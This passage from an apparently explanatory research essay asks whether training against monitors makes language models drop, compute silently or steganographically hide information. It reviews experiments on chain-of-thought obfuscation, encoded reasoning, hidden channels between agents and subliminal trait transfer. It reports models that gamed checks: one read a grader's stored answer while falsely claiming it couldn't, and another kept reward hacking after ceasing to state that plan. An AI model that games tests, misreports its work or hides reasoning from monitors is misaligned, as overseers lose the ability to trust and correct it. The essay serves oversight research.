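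Runs B and C are therefore clear examples of dropping. The model stopped writing out its reasoning and lost much of its accuracy, although reasoning in a useful code would have earned a reward of 2.5 instead of 1.5. In run D, a wrong answer earned nothing, however unreadable the text was. The model kept its legible reasoning and gained some extra reward by repeating its last sentence many times, which partly fooled the weaker classifier.

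The rewards help to explain where each run stopped. In B and C, the model could earn most of the available reward with nonsense, and it then had to find useful reasoning among unreadable texts. In D, it could start from useful reasoning, but each step towards making it unreadable had to keep the answer correct. Changing the order of the two goals changed which one the model gave up, but didn't help it combine them.

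The partial credit makes a completely flat reward an unlikely explanation. A model in run D could have left out a few vowels and received a slightly higher rating if it still solved the problem. It may rarely have tried this, or made more mistakes when it did. Roger suggests that small language models don't understand English deeply enough to compress their reasoning easily. A commenter predicted that useful illegible reasoning would need a model 10 to 1,000 times larger, or 15 billion to 1.5 trillion weights.

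Roger advises readers to treat the negative results with a lot of caution. The model was weak and the training was small by the standards of AI companies. He didn't systematically search for the best settings against the stronger classifier. However, the model had learned to fool the weaker classifier with the same settings, and he trained it against the stronger one for ten times as long as that had taken. He also reports rewards on the training problems, not on new ones. Memorisation should make those rewards overstate the model's ability, so it can't explain why they stayed so low.

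Unreadable text is also easier for a model to learn than steganography, because it doesn't have to look innocent, though a monitor could flag it as soon as it appeared. Roger removed the requirement to look innocent to give the model a better chance, and he agrees that hidden reasoning seems harder to learn.

Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to follow a given encoding scheme while tracking a state with two possible values over five steps. When the text could look strange, the model learned to encode its reasoning almost immediately. Hiding values that the prompt had already supplied took about a hundred training steps. When the model had to work out the values and hide them in an ordinary answer, it encoded only 69% of them correctly after 760 training steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first value right but was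 close to chance from the third onwards.

Schulz and colleagues' model learned openly encoded reasoning easily, while Roger's never did. Schulz's model was more than 20 times larger, its task was far simpler, and it was rewarded for each correctly encoded step. The scheme it was given probably wasn't the decisive advantage, because it also learned quickly when it designed its own. Roger's model had to find a notation general enough for thousands of different maths problems, and it was rewarded only for the final answer and for looking unreadable. Its failure makes it unlikely that the same model, with the same training, could have hidden that mathematics in innocent prose. The failure is much weaker evidence about whether a model could learn a code for one or two simple facts.

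## When forbidden words disappear, has the information gone?

A monitor's count of forbidden words can fall to zero for several reasons. Suppose one model does the whole used-car task, and a penalty has removed every mention of the crash history from its written reasoning. The model may have dropped the history, used it silently or encoded it in other wording. Or it may never have needed the history, for example if the reward depended only on mileage. The question of why models give up reward arises only if the model needed the information and has stopped using it.

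### Words that do no work

A code can earn extra reward only if the words it replaces helped the model decide. If the model decides just as well without writing about the crash, deleting the words ends the penalty without reducing the rest of the reward, and a code can't improve on that. The words would then disappear even if exploration were perfect and the network had no preference for simple solutions.

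The toy model shows what happens when the words matter only a little. Let k be the share of cars for which the model works out the right decision silently, and suppose it guesses on the rest unless a code helps. Then

accuracy = (1 + k)/2 + (1 − k)xy/2

At k = 0.9, the model is right 95% of the time without a code, and both of the code's slopes are a tenth of their former size. Distinguishing them from noise takes about 19 times as many episodes. A KL penalty also pulls a faint code back to zero once its coefficient exceeds 0.05, compared with 0.5 before. Skaf and colleagues used a starting coefficient of 0.2 in one task, which would be more than enough to do this.

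A model is especially unlikely to rely on text that it writes after it has finished reasoning. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* describes experiments that penalised only a model's final output. The researchers asked readers for tasks in which such training might produce steganography. In the July 2025 discussion under the note, a commenter who had worked on the theory-of-mind experiment suggested having the model recap the story after its reasoning, and penalising names only in the recap. But the commenter expected the model simply to leave the names out, because it would already have worked out the answer.

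That prediction follows from the reward, but it is not an observed result. The names would be needed again if a second model had to answer the question from the recap alone, as the receiver does in the two-model car example.

### How a penalty on the output reached the reasoning

The note's own experiments showed that a penalty can remove words from text it doesn't cover. Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, read which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. It reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the explanation, but the word also became rarer in the reasoning and disappeared from it in some runs.

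One cause the researchers propose is that the model reads its own reasoning before it writes the output. If the reasoning avoids the forbidden word, the output is more likely to avoid it too, so the reward reinforces avoiding it in both. The same weights also produce both texts. When the researchers used one model for the reasoning and another for the output, the word sometimes survived in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs.

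Another experiment used a puzzle about the largest island in a grid. The researchers altered the stored answer so that the model could never pass by solving the puzzle honestly. The model could run commands, and it could pass only by editing the file that checked its answer or by reading the stored answer from that file. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too. The model still passed as often as before, by reading a variable called GROUND_TRUTH.

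In this case the information was still there. The model's command opened the file, and the terminal printed the answer where the model could read it. The phrase had only been a comment on the command, which worked equally well without it.

The researchers also tried a language model as the monitor, which penalised the output for any mention of reading the file. Such mentions became rarer in both the output and the reasoning, and the pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without a penalty. Some of that loss may have been temporary, since one run of 40,000 episodes reached a pass rate of 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for runs of 10,000. In most attempts, the model read the file's code and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. A monitor that saw the commands could catch this false statement without having to decipher anything, because it is in plain English.

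### Misbehaviour that continued in silence

Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern at OpenAI earlier in 2025, when they penalised the chain of thought itself. Under strong training pressure, the model stopped stating its intention to exploit flaws in a task, but much of the reward hacking continued. They advised developers not to train a chain of thought to look good.

The model still exploited the flaw, so whatever led it to do so must still have been somewhere in its computation. But the result doesn't prove that the model encoded its plan in the remaining text. That would require the text to contain the plan and the model's later actions to depend on it. A model may be able to go straight from noticing a weak test to exploiting it, without stating the plan first. In that case, the penalty removed a useful warning but nothing the model relied on.

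The difference matters for oversight because a better reader could in principle recover a plan that is in the wording, but no reader of the text can recover one that the model forms internally without affecting the wording.

### Reasoning over a row of dots

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, by replacing the reasoning with dots. They trained a small transformer with 34 million weights to detect whether a list contained three groups of digits that add up to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit groups, the model was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which was close to chance. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it was right every time.

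The dots are identical, so they can't carry a code, but the network has a separate internal state at each dot. One state can hold the sum of one pair of groups, and a later layer can check whether a third group completes it. The researchers froze most of a trained network and retrained its last attention layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original number, so the network was doing useful computation at the dots.

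This was hard for the model to learn. It succeeded when half its training examples contained worked solutions whose steps could all be done in parallel. When it trained on examples with dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. Worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help in eight of nine runs. Dots also can't replace reasoning that requires many successive steps, because they allow more computation in parallel but don't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence.

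Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler text. That is no longer true of the strongest models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested large open models that nobody had specially trained to use filler. On chains of simple equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts, such as atomic numbers, and add them, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, didn't gain on addition at all.

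The models can also write the dots themselves. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25 instead.

If forbidden words vanish from a capable model's reasoning and accuracy holds up, internal computation is a plausible explanation. It is less plausible for tasks with too many dependent steps to do without writing them out. Another commenter under the research note suggested adding dependent steps to the detector puzzle by having the final detector respond only to objects that set off a warm-colour detector and either a soft-object or a round-object detector. A model might still solve that without writing out the steps, but a longer version would require them. Brauer and colleagues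 cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that when models need the chain of thought to do a task, they struggle to evade monitors without significant help.

### A leak that the adversary missed

Information can also remain in a form that the current observer no longer detects. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using small networks that predate today's language models. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier used the numbers to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained at the same time to predict the writer's race from the same numbers, with dialect as a proxy for race. Training adjusted the encoder to make the sentiment classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

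The data contained equal numbers of Black and white authors, so guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which looks like complete removal. The researchers then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the finished encoder's numbers for the same tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and accuracy on tweets that the encoder hadn't trained on was 59.7%.

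The table compares the new classifiers with classifiers that use the output of an encoder trained without an adversary. In the mention task, the network had to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
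| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, but it removed very little in the gender and age experiments. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the figure from 56.0% to 54.8%, and the network couldn't learn the main task when trained against ten.

Nothing rewarded the encoder for preserving race, so it hadn't learned a covert code. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that race was still detectable partly because of rare words. A word typical of one group may occur too rarely for training to change how the encoder represents it. The tweets that the new classifiers consistently got right did contain rarer words.

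A classifier that is right 56% of the time extracts only about a hundredth of a bit from each tweet, but these small leaks can add up. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same author would be right about 89% of the time. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower.

Later researchers have had trouble removing the remaining information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that on most of their datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the unwanted concept as ordinary training did. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that provably prevents linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but the guarantee doesn't cover other classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept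 Erasure*, showed that more flexible classifiers could still partly recover attributes that several earlier methods had tried to erase, including some methods that retrain the language model itself.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) still describes it as unclear whether earlier nonlinear methods remove an attribute or only make it harder to recover. With the paper's own method, new classifiers correctly predicted gender from representations of biographies only about 56% of the time, which Simai and colleagues describe as roughly chance, while accuracy on the person's profession was about 74%. At the same level of removal, accuracy on profession was about 56% and 61% with the two versions of the method from Akbari and colleagues. Simai and colleagues prove that removal is complete under ideal conditions, but real training may not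 meet them.

A monitor used in training is in the same position as the adversary. If it finds no forbidden information, the model has learned to produce text in which that monitor finds none, but another reader may still find it.

### Telling the cases apart

The table shows what we would expect from a single model that has read the inspection report and no longer mentions crashes.

| What happened | Accuracy compared with a model that never saw the crash history | Changing the suspect wording | New decoder reading only the text | Probe of the model's activations |
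|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never needed the history | Same, with no loss after the penalty | No effect | Finds nothing | May find the history |
| The model stopped using it | Same, after a loss | No effect | Finds nothing | May find the history |
| The model uses it internally | Higher | Little effect | Finds nothing | Should find the history |
| The model encodes it in the text | Higher | Changes decisions | Finds the history | Should find the history |

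The accuracy comparison requires a baseline model trained on the same task, but with the crash history deleted from the reports it reads. Random guessing is too low a baseline, because a low price or new panels may suggest a crash even without the history. If a penalised model beats the baseline on cars it wasn't trained on, it is still using the history, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether it does so silently or through a code. The comparison also can't detect information that doesn't help with the task, such as race in the sentiment experiment.

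Researchers can test for a code by altering the text before the model decides. They can swap particular words, as in the coin-flip experiment, or have another model paraphrase the whole passage. A paraphrase may leave intact a code that depends on tone or the order of topics. Changing a few words may have little effect if the model spreads one bit over dozens of choices.

A fall in accuracy can be misleading too. The experiments with dots suggest that deleting text also leaves the model less room for internal computation. Even rearranging meaningless text can lower accuracy. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall one fact and add a number to it, it was about 10 points less accurate with scrambled numbers or letters as filler than with the same filler in order. A fair test therefore needs a control that disrupts the text equally but leaves the suspected code intact. The evidence would be better if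 the model's decision flipped whenever the suspected signal did.

A newly trained decoder can find signals that the monitor has missed. It needs plenty of labelled examples, and it should be tested on cars that weren't in its training data, since it can memorise those that were. It may still miss a code that combines many choices through parity, which networks learn poorly. It may also succeed when there is no code, by using an honest remark about the low price. Training the same decoder on text from the baseline model would show how much such remarks reveal. The steganographic gap is a related comparison between two readers. If the decoder finds a code, researchers still have to alter the text to learn whether the model's decision depends on it.

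Probes, which are usually small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can detect information that never reaches the text. But a model that has read about a crash may keep some trace of the crash even if it doesn't use that information. The probe may also be detecting something else, because Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. If most crashed cars are old, a probe for crashes may partly be detecting age.

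Brauer and colleagues converted the internal states at the filler positions directly into the words they most resembled, so they didn't need to train a probe. A second language model interpreted the resulting lists and recovered the hidden intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time on problems that the first model had solved. This method can't detect computation in attention patterns or in parts of the internal state that don't correspond to words. The problems also had simple intermediate values, such as a number or a city, and nobody had trained the models to evade inspection.

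Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by copying activations from one problem (the source) into another. Brauer and colleagues did this at the dots for pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts. The answer to the source problem rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the equation task, the copying changed 34.7% of answers, but only 6.4% became the answer to the source problem. Most of the other changes just made the answer wrong, which damage to almost any part of the network could do.

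## Under what conditions does training hide information instead?

Neural networks have learned to hide detailed information when the training algorithm could calculate how a slight change to any part of the sender's message would affect the receiver. Reinforcement learning on text can't do this because wording doesn't change by slight amounts. For example, a description either opens with the tyres or it doesn't. The clearest examples of hiding come from small networks built in 2016 and 2017, but some recent language-model systems could be trained in a similar way.

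### Photographs hidden in maps

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a system that translates aerial photographs into maps and back. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. They trained both networks on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps using CycleGAN, a method that doesn't require matching each photograph to its map.

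It combines two goals. The first is that the generated images should look real. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and training penalises F and G for images that don't pass. The second is to minimise the cycle-consistency loss:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term measures how much a photograph changes when the networks turn it into a map and back. The second measures how much a map changes when they turn it into a photograph and back.

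F is therefore a sender, G is its receiver, and the discriminator that inspects the maps is a monitor. A photograph contains details that don't belong on a map, such as the colour of a roof. G needs these details to reproduce the photograph, but if F draws them, the discriminator can identify the map as a fake.

F, the network that turned photographs into maps, learned to hide details of the photographs in the maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey on the generated map, but G, the network that turned maps back into photographs, restored the dots exactly. Increasing the map's contrast revealed faint variation in areas that had looked blank.

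They then tested whether G relied on that variation. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the information was in differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the visible map.

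The code was also roughly additive. The researchers edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Additive codes are much easier for networks to learn than codes based on parity, so we would expect training to find this kind.

### What the gradient adds

The error in the rebuilt photograph reaches F through G. By the chain rule, the effect of F's weights on the error is a product of three factors:

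(effect of the rebuilt photograph on the error) × (effect of the map on the rebuilt photograph) × (effect of F's weights on the map)

The middle factor covers every pixel of the map, so training can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter would bring the rebuilt photograph closer to the original. A map of 256 by 256 pixels would therefore give F more than 65,000 separate corrections from a single photograph, whereas a policy gradient method would give the whole map one score.

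The used-car example shows what this changes. Suppose the sender can transmit a number instead of choosing an opening. It sends x for a crashed car and −x for an undamaged one, and the receiver declines with probability (1 + ym)/2 after receiving the number m. For every car, the probability of a correct decision is

(1 + xy)/2

The slopes are still y/2 and x/2, so both are zero at the uninformative point. But if training can differentiate this probability directly, each car gives the exact slope. With sampled openings and decisions, distinguishing the slope from noise took about 10,000 episodes when y was 0.01.

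So a gradient through the channel removes the noise but not the flat region, which alone causes only a modest delay for a simple code. CycleGAN also does not start exactly at the uninformative point, because a network with random weights usually reacts at least slightly to every pixel.

Reconstructing the photograph also required the hidden information. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden detail can't contain enough information to recover the right one. Dropping the detail would have reduced F's conflict with the discriminator but left a large reconstruction error. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel to carry the missing information openly, which might make hiding it unnecessary.

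G, the receiver, also became more sensitive as training continued, so smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. At the same time, the sender learned to exploit that sensitivity, much as x and y grow together in the toy model.

Later researchers tried to remove the hidden signal. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), which concerns images of cell nuclei, proposes filtering high-frequency patterns out of the generated images. This also removes some real fine detail, but the researchers argue that the task doesn't require it.

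### The same tasks with and without gradients

CycleGAN doesn't show what would have happened without the gradient. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) gives a more direct comparison, between two ways of training agents to communicate. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent learned from reward alone which messages to send. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the agents exchanged real numbers during training, and gradients passed from the receiver back to the sender. After training, DIAL rounded the messages to bits.

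In one task, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit. They could exchange one bit at each of four steps, and they received a reward only for their final answers. Four bits are enough to distinguish ten digits, but the agents had to agree on what each bit meant. DIAL learned a binary code and reached the best possible performance, while RIAL failed to learn.

The researchers explained the difference with a simplified game in which the reward is +1 or −1, depending on both agents' digits and the receiver's action. As in the car example, every message has the same average reward until the receiver uses it. The gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in each episode, so its corrections don't cancel out in the same way. But unless the receiver responds at least slightly to the message, every correction is zero.

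RIAL did better in an easier task based on a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only by switching a light on or off. With three agents, RIAL and DIAL both found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes, although DIAL was faster when the agents shared their weights. With four agents, RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. DIAL with separate weights did about as well as RIAL with shared weights.

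The comparison is good evidence that gradients and shared weights make codes easier to learn. It is less direct evidence about hiding, because no monitor penalised the messages. RIAL's success with three agents shows that reward alone can be enough to learn a code when the task is small.

### Learning to keep a secret

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained two networks, Alice and Bob, to communicate while a third, Eve, eavesdropped. Alice had to send Bob a 16-bit message, and both received the same 16-bit key. Eve received the transmission but not the key. Training rewarded Alice and Bob when Bob recovered the message and Eve did no better than guessing, and gradients passed from Bob back to Alice.

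In one successful run, Bob and Eve both began to decode the messages. After about 10,000 steps, Alice and Bob changed their code, and Eve then decoded the messages less accurately than Bob. But only 10 of 20 runs met the researchers' final standard, which required Bob to get almost every bit right and Eve to get at least 6 of the 16 bits wrong.

A gradient through the channel doesn't guarantee that networks will learn to hide information. Ding and colleagues also used one, but their networks often failed to hide even a single bit. This may be partly because they had to round each message to 0 or 1, while Abadi and Andersen's networks could send intermediate values.

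How well the codes hid information also depended on the eavesdropper. In the 14 runs that initially seemed successful, the Eve used in training got more than 7.3 bits wrong on average, close to the 8 expected from guessing. When Abadi and Andersen trained new Eves against the finished codes, the best one for each code got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong. The codes had partly adapted to the Eve they were trained against. They also weren't steganography, because the transmissions didn't have to look like ordinary messages.

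### Language models that exchange vectors

These experiments are about a decade old and used networks far smaller than current language models. They are relevant again because some language-model agents now exchange vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes agents that send each other their last hidden states, the numbers that a model would normally convert into words. A small trained adapter prepares these states for the receiving model. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), the agents write text by gradually filling in masked words. Each agent sends a message of four vectors of 128 numbers, and no agent sees another's text. At 16 bits per number, a message can hold up to 8,192 bits, though the useful content may be much smaller.

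*Learning to Communicate* (2026) restores the missing gradient. Its agents pass each other internal states from their attention layers, and training treats the whole group as one network. An error in the last agent's answer can therefore adjust what an earlier agent sends, as in DIAL.

A monitor that reads only text would miss anything in the vectors. If the sender in the car example could also send a vector, a penalty on its wording might remove every mention of the crash from the text, but the receiver could still get the information from the vector, without any covert code in the text.

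Developers could train another monitor to read the vectors. But if they also penalised the agents whenever that monitor detected forbidden information, they would recreate much of CycleGAN's set-up, with the monitor as the discriminator. The agents might then learn to hide the information from it. This prediction comes from small image networks and may not hold for language models.

### Traits that pass through random-looking numbers

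Information can also pass between models without any pressure to send or hide it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed any references to owls from the output and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on what remained.

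The student also came to prefer owls. Students based on GPT-4.1 named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on numbers from a neutral model. These figures come from Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, which covered the study when *Nature* published it in April 2026.

The original study included a theorem about why this might happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much each output on the number prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about JΔ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between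 that step and the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts are unchanged. The prompts don't need to be related to owls. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different J, and the overlap can be negative.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the student's first step while the teacher is still near the shared starting point, but doesn't ensure that a long training run stays aligned. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar one-step case and finds that the alignment weakens when the student has far fewer outputs to imitate than the network has internal features.

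Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (June 2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that in subliminal learning the teacher's prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along its learned vector removed more than half of the trait. Other models represent the same concepts differently, which could explain why transfer between models is difficult.

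In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. It was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of trainable weights, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student model's answers contained "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with an empty one.

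Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disputed part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They obtained transfer when training all the weights, and also between models that started with different weights. But most of their detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights, so the disagreement may partly be due to differences between models.

The results suggest that a shared initial model helps but isn't essential. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of runs produced a student with a stronger preference than any control student. In those runs, the probability of naming the target animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of runs exceeded every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Sharing an initial model didn't consistently help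 when students learned directly from the teacher's word probabilities instead of its numbers.

Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. In the small models, multiplying one factor for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close their stages were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. As in the toy model, little transferred when a teacher that transmitted well was paired with a student that received poorly.

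### Why subliminal learning isn't a covert code

Nothing in these experiments trained the teacher to transmit its preference. No monitor penalised it for mentioning owls, no reward depended on what the student learned, and its weights didn't change in response to the student. The numbers carried traces of that preference as a side effect.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals without using a teacher. They trained the models on uniformly random numbers and chose which numbers to exclude from the training signal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions trained from different random starting points. These preliminary results suggest that the link between numbers and animals lies in the model being trained, so a sender doesn't have to invent it.

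The student also acquires the preference through weight updates, often over thousands of examples, rather than by decoding the numbers as it reads them. The receiver in the car example has to recover one car's history from one description, which is much harder. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that two copies of a model could immediately exchange secrets.

The effect still matters for how codes might begin, because a reward for hidden communication could strengthen any accidental links between wording and content that two models share. It also isn't limited to favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a new capability, a tendency to hack in an agentic task, and a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, but the results were sensitive to the precise set-up.

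### Which conditions favour hiding?

A gradient through the channel and bonuses for using it, which make the reward denser, have each been close to decisive in direct comparisons. Neither comparison involved a monitor. A dense reward can help even without such a gradient because it reinforces progress before the final result improves. A shared model, an initial correlation or worked examples can help the models past the stage where a faint code brings almost no reward. Gradual penalties give a model time to find a substitute before it abandons the task.

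When a model needs the information for its task, hiding it scores better than dropping it, but the need doesn't help the model discover how to hide it. This explains why models often dropped information they needed when no other condition for hiding was present. In CycleGAN, the message was indispensable, but training also provided a gradient and an error measured at every pixel, so its success doesn't show how much each condition contributed.

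| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the channel | Chu and colleagues' networks hid photographic detail; Foerster and colleagues' agents learned a digit code with gradients but not from reward alone | Small networks, and no monitor in the digit task |
| Dense reward | Bonuses for using the channel raised Eccles and colleagues' success rate from none of 50 runs to all 50 | The agents had no reason to hide; Schulz and colleagues' model still struggled to hide its reasoning when each correct step earned reward |
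| Shared initial model | Preferences passed much more strongly between identical models in Tang and colleagues' number experiments | The transmission was unintended and required training on the messages |
| Initial correlation | Reward strengthened the colour words that Roger had seeded in film reviews | The words already had suitable meanings, and anyone could read them |
| Worked examples | Solutions that already used substitutes helped Skaf and colleagues' model learn faster | The examples supplied the code, so the model didn't have to invent it |
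| Gradual penalties | Skaf and colleagues obtained coin-flip substitutes after introducing the penalty in stages | They didn't test this change separately, and only one of three final runs reached the highest reward |
| Indispensable information | Chu and colleagues' networks couldn't rebuild photographs from honest maps; Skaf and colleagues' theory-of-mind model lost accuracy, then recovered with substitute names | Roger's mathematics model gave up reasoning that it needed |

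## Do more capable models avoid the learning problem?

Most of the models that failed to learn a covert code were small and had to find the code through random variation in their wording. A more capable model might not need to, because its pretraining data included text about ciphers and hidden messages, and it may be able to predict which signals the receiver will interpret correctly. If it adopts the convention of mentioning the tyres first for every crashed car, it starts with the sender's half of a working code, so x in the toy model is already 1. If the receiver infers the same convention, y is close to 1 too, and training only has to make the model use the code more often.

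If this is right, we can learn little about capable models from the small-model training runs, because flat rewards and noise matter most near the uninformative point. But most of the evidence is about what models can do when asked. Training can reinforce only what a model actually does, and a model that can use a code on request may never use one otherwise.

### How two copies could agree in advance

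Two players can sometimes coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do better because many pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. The colour associations that may have helped Karpov and colleagues' models are another example.

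Two copies of one model should share many focal points, since they have the same weights. Suppose that when asked which opening suits a crashed car, each copy chooses the tyres 60% of the time and the paint 40%, with the reverse for an undamaged car. If the sender and receiver follow these leanings, x and y both start at 0.2. Accuracy is only 52%, but the slope is as large as the noise after about 25 episodes, compared with 10,000 when x and y start at 0.01. If each copy follows the convention 90% of the time, accuracy starts at 82%.

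A shared focal point also makes the two halves point the same way, which an accidental link does only about half the time.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players tried to choose the same answer as each other. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer sometimes depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed with one another more often than a mixed group of models did.

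OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B coordinated no better at higher reasoning settings, and sometimes worse. It often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. This counts against one part of the objection. The models seem to agree because they share habits, and thinking harder about the other player doesn't make them agree more.

### Passing a secret to a copy

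Those players did not have to hide their messages from anyone. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether a model could signal to a separate copy of itself in ordinary text. The sender received two words, one of them secretly the target, and wrote a description of each. The receiver had to pick the target from the descriptions. The prompts explained the game to both copies but gave them no code for signaling the target.

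Each model played 300 word pairs twice, with the target switched the second time. A pair counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. In one version, the sender could use any signal. In the other, its prompt included an instruction to conceal the signal, and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the descriptions for obvious hints.

| Model | Success with open signals allowed | Success when hiding, with obvious hints counted as failures |
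|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.0% | 4.7% |

Many of the high scores in the open version came from senders that stated which word was the target. Most models did far worse when they had to hide the signal. Scores can fall below 25% because Shirnin and Kudelya counted unfinished answers as failures, and some models used up their token limit revising their plans.

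Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is the best evidence here for the objection. The identity of the target is a single bit, like the crash history, and the model conveyed it reliably without any training on the game. Schulz and colleagues trained the model at the bottom of the table to hide its reasoning, so their difficulties may partly reflect a weak starting point. But capability doesn't explain everything, since the larger DeepSeek model did worse at hiding than the smaller one.

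The test was easier than a real training task in several ways. Both copies knew that a signal was coming, but the receiver in the car example has no particular reason to look for one. The checker looked only for hints that a casual reader would notice. The models also ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Reinforcement learning needs more random sampling, which could make two copies agree less often.

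Models from different families coordinated less well, so a monitor from another family might miss a convention that a copy of the sender would guess.

### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

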